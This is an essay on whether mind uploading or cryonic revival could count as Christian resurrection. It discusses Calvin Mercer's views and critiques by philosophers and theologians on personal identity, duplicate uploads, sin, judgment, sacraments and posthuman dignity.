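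An all-powerful God could presumably make two replicas. Hick ruled this out by defining a "replica", which he wrote in quotation marks, as unique and unable to exist alongside the original. Olson calls much the same rule arbitrary. A believer can add that God would never make a second replica, though a customer could not expect the same of an uploading clinic. The believer would still have to say what makes the single replica the person who died.

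Olson imagines two societies that have the same scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British Wittgenstein Society wants a replica to question about his work, because questioning the man himself might be cruel, while the Austrian society wants Wittgenstein back. There seems to be nothing either could do differently from the other to get the result it wants. If God works only from a perfect description of the dead, it is hard to say how raising Wittgenstein would differ from making a replica of him.

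Part of Chia's own account is open to this objection. Following the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann, he holds that when a body disintegrates, the person's whole lived shape, or *Gestalt*, remains before God. If God used only the *Gestalt*, God could raise two people from it. Chia avoids this result only because he also requires the raised person to have the same soul and body.

Others also require the same body. Merricks (2009), in *The Resurrection of the Body*, takes this to be the shared teaching of rabbinic Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and Mugg and Turner (2017), in *Why a Bodily Resurrection?*, defend it from the Bible. But it is hard to explain how even God could bring back a body that no longer exists. In "The Possibility of Resurrection" (1978), the Christian philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that gathering the old atoms would not be enough. A man of seventy may have none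 of the atoms he had at ten, so God could assemble both sets and produce two people with a claim to be him. Van Inwagen also imagined monks who say they own a manuscript in Augustine's handwriting that once burned and that God re-created. He thought it could not be the same manuscript, since Augustine never touched the new one.

Van Inwagen suggested that God might remove each corpse at death and leave a likeness for the mourners to bury, or might keep only the brain and central nervous system. He meant this as a way resurrection could happen, not as a claim about what God does. His suggestion closely resembles cryonics. A frozen head at Alcor's facility in Arizona would provide the continuity he was looking for, if doctors could ever revive it, but a scan would not. This supports Mercer's view that restoring the same body need not raise doubts about who has come back.

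### If a person is a soul, an embodied whole or a pattern

People who believe in a separable soul have the easiest answer to duplication. God could make ten bodies for Ruth, but only the body that received her one soul would be hers. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, points out that if people have such souls, a brain scan would miss something essential, although God might still give a computer a soul. The computer would be Ruth only if God gave it her soul, and talking to it would not reveal whether God had done so.

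Mercer cannot easily use this answer, because he thinks of persons as embodied wholes. On that view, scan-and-copy leaves the whole person behind, and giving the upload a robotic body would only make a second whole. This is awkward for Mercer because psychosomatic unity, his reason for saying that a resurrected person needs a body, is also a strong reason to deny that an upload would be the person who died. Gradual replacement would fit his view better, provided that one body stayed alive and in use throughout. *Personal Ontology* (2024) is more pessimistic, doubting that copying could move anyone into a computer, whatever kind of thing a person is.

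Patternists can say that all ten uploads are Ruth. Walker explains this by distinguishing types from tokens. *Hamlet* is one play, the type, with many copies, the tokens. The uploads would likewise be ten tokens of one type, Ruth. Walker accepts that a destructive scan ends the original token, but thinks this may be worth it if the type survives. Goldwater (2021) also argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading could work only if a mind were an abstract object that can have many instances, like a book. He adds that the leading theories of personal identity assume a mind is not such an object.

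Olson objects that patterns do not think or change. Someone who moves chairs from a square into a circle changes the arrangement of the chairs, but the square does not become a circle. People do change, for example when they fall asleep, so a person can at most be one instance of a pattern. Survival as a pattern would also be a disappointing form of resurrection, because a widower who hopes to see his wife again wants her, not a new instance of her pattern.

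Chia and Walker both use an imagined murder case to test how much psychology matters to identity, and they reach opposite conclusions. Chia imagines moving a murderer's mind into another man's body, and finds it absurd that the other man would then be guilty. Walker imagines a murderer who steps into a replicating machine and comes out with a new body. If identity depended on the body, the murderer would no longer be guilty. Walker's case is the better test because it doesn't involve an innocent person's body. But he offers it as a reason for society to adopt a rule, and a useful legal rule could still be wrong about who survives.

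Some believers have described the soul as a pattern. Theos quotes the physicist and theologian John Polkinghorne, who called it the "information-bearing pattern" in which the body's matter is organised. Theos argues that only God could hold a person's whole pattern, because it includes their relationships with the rest of creation.

The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon is more hopeful about technology. In *Mormon Bodies and Mind Uploading* (2015), he argues that uploading is compatible with Mormonism if people understand it as moving a mind from one physical basis to another. He stresses how much Mormon scripture values bodies, and cites a passage that calls bodily death an "awful monster". In *Quantum Archeology Resurrected You* (2011), he asks what important difference there would be between a dead person and someone rebuilt from the same information, since living bodies replace their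 parts and people lose consciousness every night. But a sleeper wakes with the same brain, so sleep is a poor comparison for starting again with a new one. Mercer and Trothen edited the collection that includes Cannon's *Mormonism Mandates Transhumanism* (2017).

Patternism may also undermine the reason for wanting to upload. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people's usual reason for wanting to become posthuman makes sense only if identity is more than their physical and psychological features, but that they usually think becoming posthuman is possible because they take identity to be just a pattern of such features.

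Olson tests what people care about by imagining kidnappers who copy his brain harmlessly and then torture either him or the upload. If uploading preserved everything that matters, he should have no selfish preference, but he would much rather they tortured the upload. He admits that this reaction could be mistaken. Walker imagines aliens who warn someone of a stroke that will permanently damage their mind, and offer to let a healthy replica live instead. Most of the people he informally asked would choose the replica, which suggests the opposite conclusion, but they may have been choosing the best available substitute without believing that they would survive. Wanting a substitute could be a good enough reason for a dying person to upload, but a substitute would not meet Mercer's requirement that the same person rise.

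## Sin, judgment and whether uploads could be saved

Even if Ruth survived as an upload, she might lack much of what Christians hope for. She could live for a million years and still be selfish, lonely or cruel. Christians expect resurrection to end sin and suffering as well as death, and to be part of God's renewal of the whole creation.

Cootsona's *But I Still Love Technology…*, an Easter meditation for churches, responds to Mercer and Trothen's 2021 textbook by contrasting God's promises with technology's. The table shows a similar contrast for uploading.

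| | Resurrection | Uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings it about? | God | Engineers, though God might work through them |
| What does it free people from? | Sin, suffering and death | Ageing, disease and the limits of the body |
| Who shares it? | People of every nation and period, in a renewed creation | People whose brains someone preserved and scanned, and who could probably afford it |
| How long does it last? | For ever | As long as someone maintains the computers |

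The textbook suggests that cryonics could be the technological means by which God resurrects people. Cootsona calls this a "pale analogy" at best, and says he isn't sure he wants to spend eternal life in his present body. That misses Mercer's point, since Mercer expects revived patients to have transformed bodies. Cootsona's stronger objection is that God's promise is open to everyone and doesn't depend on technology continuing to work.

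The two hopes also involve different values. *Humanity 2.0?* (2025), a discussion paper from ISCAST, an Australian organisation focused on Christianity and science, associates transhumanism with very long life, high intelligence and wellbeing, while it associates Christian ideas of flourishing with justice, sacrifice and mercy.

### Mercer's replies to four objections

At the end of *Resurrection of the Body and Cryonics*, Mercer answers four objections to treating the revival of a frozen patient as resurrection. Some of his replies work better for uploads than for frozen patients, and others work worse.

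The first objection is that cryonics saves individuals, while Christians hope for a renewed community. Mercer replies that a community cannot rise unless its members do, so reviving individuals could lay the groundwork for a renewed community. This is true but answers only a small part of the objection. A woman who woke after 300 years would find her husband and children gone unless they had been frozen too. Mercer quotes Peters's comment that Jesus's resurrection carried God's promise "to renew all creation", but the revival of one patient carries no promise to anyone else. Uploads might form close communities with one another, but most people who have ever lived would be missing because nobody preserved their brains.

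Critics might also say that the new creation will be free of sin, whereas enhanced people could behave as badly as anyone. Mercer largely agrees. He says moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to make people behave better, might in theory produce a sinless future, but admits that depending on it is "something of a reach".

Mercer is right to hesitate. Winyard (2020) holds in *Transhumanism* that sin separates people from God and that only the Holy Spirit can restore that relationship. A drug might make a man less violent without reconciling him to God or to the people he hurt.

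Moral enhancement might be easier with uploads, because programmers could edit their minds directly. But the programmers would be sinners too, with great power over the people they edited, and a heavily edited upload might no longer be the same person. Augustine taught that the saints in heaven will be unable to sin and will still have free will, so Christians who agree with him can't argue that being unable to sin would in itself make an upload unfree. They can still object to programmers making people sinless.

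Mercer's answer about judgment is the weakest of the four. Christians traditionally believe that God will raise the dead to judge them, and he admits that this "does not cohere well" with a creation transformed by technology. He replies only that radical enhancement will not fit neatly into any traditional doctrine, so doctrines will have to stretch. This concedes a lot, because Christians expect God's judgment to bring justice to victims whom no court helped. A dictator who could afford cryonics, for example, might wake up without having answered to anyone.

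Mercer could keep the doctrine by saying that God will judge revived patients on the last day. But their revival would then come before the final resurrection and be more like the raising of Lazarus, though the patients would also be enhanced. Uploading adds the problem of copies. If Ruth had stolen money before a clinic made ten uploads of her, all ten would remember the theft, and it is unclear which of them God should hold responsible.

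The last objection is that a revived body would still decay, whereas resurrection leads to eternal life. Mercer answers that future technology would keep repairing the body, and that patients could be frozen again whenever doctors lacked a cure. This might give them very long lives, but an accident or a bankrupt cryonics company could still end them, while the resurrected body Paul describes is imperishable and needs no repair.

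Uploads do better here because programs don't age and engineers can back them up. But restoring a backup raises the same doubts about identity as making the first upload, and no computer could run for ever in a universe that is running out of usable energy. According to Winyard, a transhumanist movement called Terasem recognises this energy problem and promises "joyful immortality via the control of cosmic physics" before the year 2600. Mercer makes no such promise. Christians don't need the present universe to last, since they expect God to make a new one.

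### Can technology be a means of grace?

Mercer sees no need to choose between God and engineers, because he adopts Hefner's idea of the created co-creator. He finds support for it in Genesis, where God tells the first humans to multiply and care for the garden, and their descendants make tools and build cities. If God continues to create through human work, new technologies and even new kinds of being can be part of God's creation. In his 2020 article, Mercer writes that technology can be "a means of grace", a phrase Christians often use for practices such as baptism, through which they believe God acts on people.

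Winyard agrees that God gave humans creative work to do, and he thinks that relieving pain through technology is a way of loving one's neighbour. But he calls salvation "God's work exclusively" and regards the resurrection of Jesus as a miracle rather than an enhancement. He and Mercer therefore disagree more about whether humans share in the new creation than about whether they share in creation. Winyard would reject Mercer's extension of Hefner's phrase to "created co-new-creators", which Mercer uses in a footnote to the cryonics article and admits is awkward.

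Winyard also asks what difference it would make if science delivered the benefits that Christians expect from miracles. He answers that immortality apart from God would resemble hell. Mercer could agree and still say that God might use technology to bring people into a life with God. After all, Christians already believe that God acts through the person who performs a baptism.

The comparison with baptism has a weakness, though. Churches baptise because they believe that Jesus told them to and that God has promised to act through it, but they have no such instruction or promise about brain scans. Mercer also regards technology as neutral in itself and warns that people can use it to build new Towers of Babel, the biblical symbol of human pride. The co-creator idea gives him no way to tell which technologies God is using, or whether an uploading clinic would be a means of grace or another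 Babel. He refers readers to a critique of Hefner's idea by the theologian Brent Waters but does not answer it.

### Gentiles, Martians and uploads

In a 2020 article, Mercer asks whether Christianity could include the new beings that technology might produce. The article appeared in a special issue on transhumanism of the American Scientific Affiliation's journal, *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*. Winyard co-edited the issue and contributed a much more critical article.

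Mercer's main example is the dispute over circumcision in the early church. God's covenant with Abraham required it, and some early Christians thought that Gentile (non-Jewish) men who followed Jesus had to be circumcised too. Paul fiercely opposed them in his letter to the Galatians. His view won, and Gentiles could join the church through faith without first becoming Jews. Mercer concludes that Christianity is "nimble" enough to accept new categories of believer, and that these might one day include cyborgs, superintelligent machines and uploads.

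He admits that such beings are "a far cry" from Gentiles, who were "unquestionably human". The difference damages his comparison more than this admission suggests. Paul's opponents thought God could save Gentiles but wanted them to meet certain conditions, and Judaism already accepted converts who did. A dispute about uploads would be about whether God saves beings of that kind at all.

Paul also bases his case for including Gentiles on what they share with Jews. In Romans he argues that all have sinned, that Jews and Gentiles have the same God, and that Christ undoes the harm that came through Adam. It isn't obvious that a mind started on a computer counts as a descendant of Adam. Paul also says that neither circumcision nor uncircumcision counts for anything (Galatians 6:15), which might support accepting an upload whose body looked strange to other church members. By the same reasoning,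 though, uploading wouldn't bring anyone closer to God.

Intelligent aliens are a better comparison because they would not be human. Mercer cites Pope Francis, who said in 2014 that he would baptise Martians if they asked, and the theologian Paul Tillich, who thought that God might become incarnate in other worlds as well as on Earth. But humans would not have made the Martians, and Mercer accepts that ideas about aliens may not transfer directly. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *A Christian Transhumanist Confession* goes further by including "post-biological superintelligences" among the beings that God creates to share in a cosmic community.

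Mercer's argument also offers little to someone who hopes to survive by uploading. If the upload is Ruth, the church doesn't need a new category for her, since she was already human. If it is someone new, God might save it, but that wouldn't help Ruth.

### Free will, fallenness and the sacraments

Mercer does not claim to have shown that God would save the new beings. He leaves open whether they would have free will, whether they would be fallen, and what kind of incarnation would address their fallenness. Free will matters to his argument because he says justification, being put right with God, requires a person to accept God's grace. A program that merely produced the right words would not have accepted grace. The case for free will is stronger for uploads than for other machines, because an upload that was conscious and reproduced the causes of a person's choices would presumably be about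 as free as that person was.

Dumsday (2017), in *Transhumanism, Theological Anthropology, and Modern Biological Taxonomy*, considers whether a new species that scientists produce from humans by genetic engineering would inherit original sin. Many Western Christians have taught that everyone inherits guilt from Adam, and most biologists define a species partly by its ancestry. Dumsday suggests that if original sin passes only to members of Adam's own species, the engineered beings might be born without it. But if it passes to all Adam's descendants and Christ's death saves only humans, they would inherit guilt from which his death could not save them.

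He is not writing about uploads, which would not be born. An upload might escape inherited guilt because it has no parents, but it would still have the original person's sinful character. If the scan worked, a resentful man's upload would be as resentful as he was and would remember his grudges.

It would still be unclear whether Christ's death could save an upload. In Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 11*, Peters reports Fowler's argument that transhumanism offers no shortcut to salvation, because God redeemed humanity by entering human flesh. An upload has no flesh, although it might have a human past. Dumsday wonders whether a member of another species could become one flesh with Christ by receiving the Eucharist, the ritual meal in which some churches believe Christ is really present. The difficulty would be greater for an upload without a body, which could not eat the bread.

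In *The Plausibility of Mind Uploading*, Žalec (2025) asks how many copies of one person could correspond to the image of God, and what the sacraments would then mean. He doesn't try to answer, but baptism shows why the question matters. Churches normally baptise a person only once. If a clinic made ten uploads of a baptised woman, a priest would have to decide whether all ten were already baptised, and the decision would depend on whether they were all her.

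Dumsday also asks what sort of body God would give the engineered beings at the resurrection. The same question arises for uploads, and it is awkward for anyone who thinks uploading is resurrection, because if God still had to raise the upload on the last day, uploading would not have been resurrection.

### Image of God and posthuman dignity

In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer*, Mercer gives only a qualified yes to AI that might produce a posthuman species. He starts from the belief that God made humans in God's image, and infers from it that humans have dignity and that God calls them to be co-creators and stewards of creation.

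Mercer says that human dignity comes from God rather than from intelligence or usefulness. He therefore rejects the common fear that a superintelligent machine would matter more than people, and he denies that a woman with advanced dementia matters less than she used to. He imagines humans and posthumans living in harmony as different creatures that God values. He also thinks that Christians should not be too quick to deny that posthumans could be persons created by God. He says that the assumption that only beings like us can matter morally may come from fear or ego.

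Being precious to God works better as a reason to protect humans than as a test of which posthumans are persons. Mercer says that an oak and a sparrow are also precious to God, so being precious does not make something a person. Dumsday points out that some theologians understand the image of God as a task God gave humans, to care for the Earth. On that view, one could argue that beings made by biotechnology lack the image because God never gave them the task. Mercer can answer that God made them through human co-creators, but then he needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't give God's image to every machine people build. Consciousness might be the difference, but Mercer accepts that it is hard to assess in AI.

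Mercer welcomes Pope Leo XIV's warning that AI must protect human beings. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente*, another post in the series, Peters quotes the pope as saying that no machine can ever replace the splendour of humanity. Mercer could accept this too, since a posthuman could have its own dignity without replacing anyone.

Mercer's main qualification is that extreme forms of transhumanism risk turning technology into an idol. He adds that posthumans would still need community and social justice, and that nothing guarantees them a better future. In reply, Peters agrees with Mercer that technology cannot save people from their sinful condition or bring "anything that looks like salvation".

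The last phrase goes further than anything Mercer says in the debate and is hard to reconcile with his earlier work. In 2017 he wrote that successful cryonics could be a technological expression of Christian resurrection, which looks something like salvation. Mercer and Peters agree that technology cannot remove sin. In his short reply, Peters doesn't say whether he also accepts Mercer's hopes for posthuman beings.

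### Is Mercer too uncritical?

Anton Brown, a pastor in Massachusetts, complains in Christ Over All's *Can I Upload My Consciousness into the Body of a Dog?* that Christian authors have generally embraced AI and transhumanism "with little to no criticism". He cites three essay collections, including Mercer and Trothen's *Religion and Transhumanism*, but counts Peters among the few critics.

The three books he cites don't support the complaint. Mercer and Trothen's collection includes a Catholic chapter by Cory Andrew Labrecque about transhumanism's "rebellion against human bodiliness". In a chapter of another, Peters asks whether transhumanism will leave sin behind. The third is called *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics*, and it contains the essay that Brown cites as an example of Peters's criticism.

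Mercer also warned about technology, writing in 2017 that people with selfish motives could turn it to dreadful ends. In 2020 he called it unwise either to accept anything science can accomplish or to see enhancement technology as the work of the Antichrist. Brown and Mercer both cite Genesis 1:31, in which God calls creation "very good". Brown takes it as a reason not to abandon the human body, while Mercer applies it to the human abilities that produce technology.

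Brown's complaint is partly justified if it means that Mercer's warnings are too general. Peters (2024) compares theologians to shoppers who feel the avocados before deciding which to buy, but Mercer rarely says which technologies he would reject. In a 2022 review of *Religion and the Technological Future*, Winyard criticised Mercer and Trothen for not working out criteria by which believers could judge particular enhancements. In the 2026 debate, Mercer warns against making an idol of technology but still doesn't explain how someone who wanted to upload could tell whether they were doing so.
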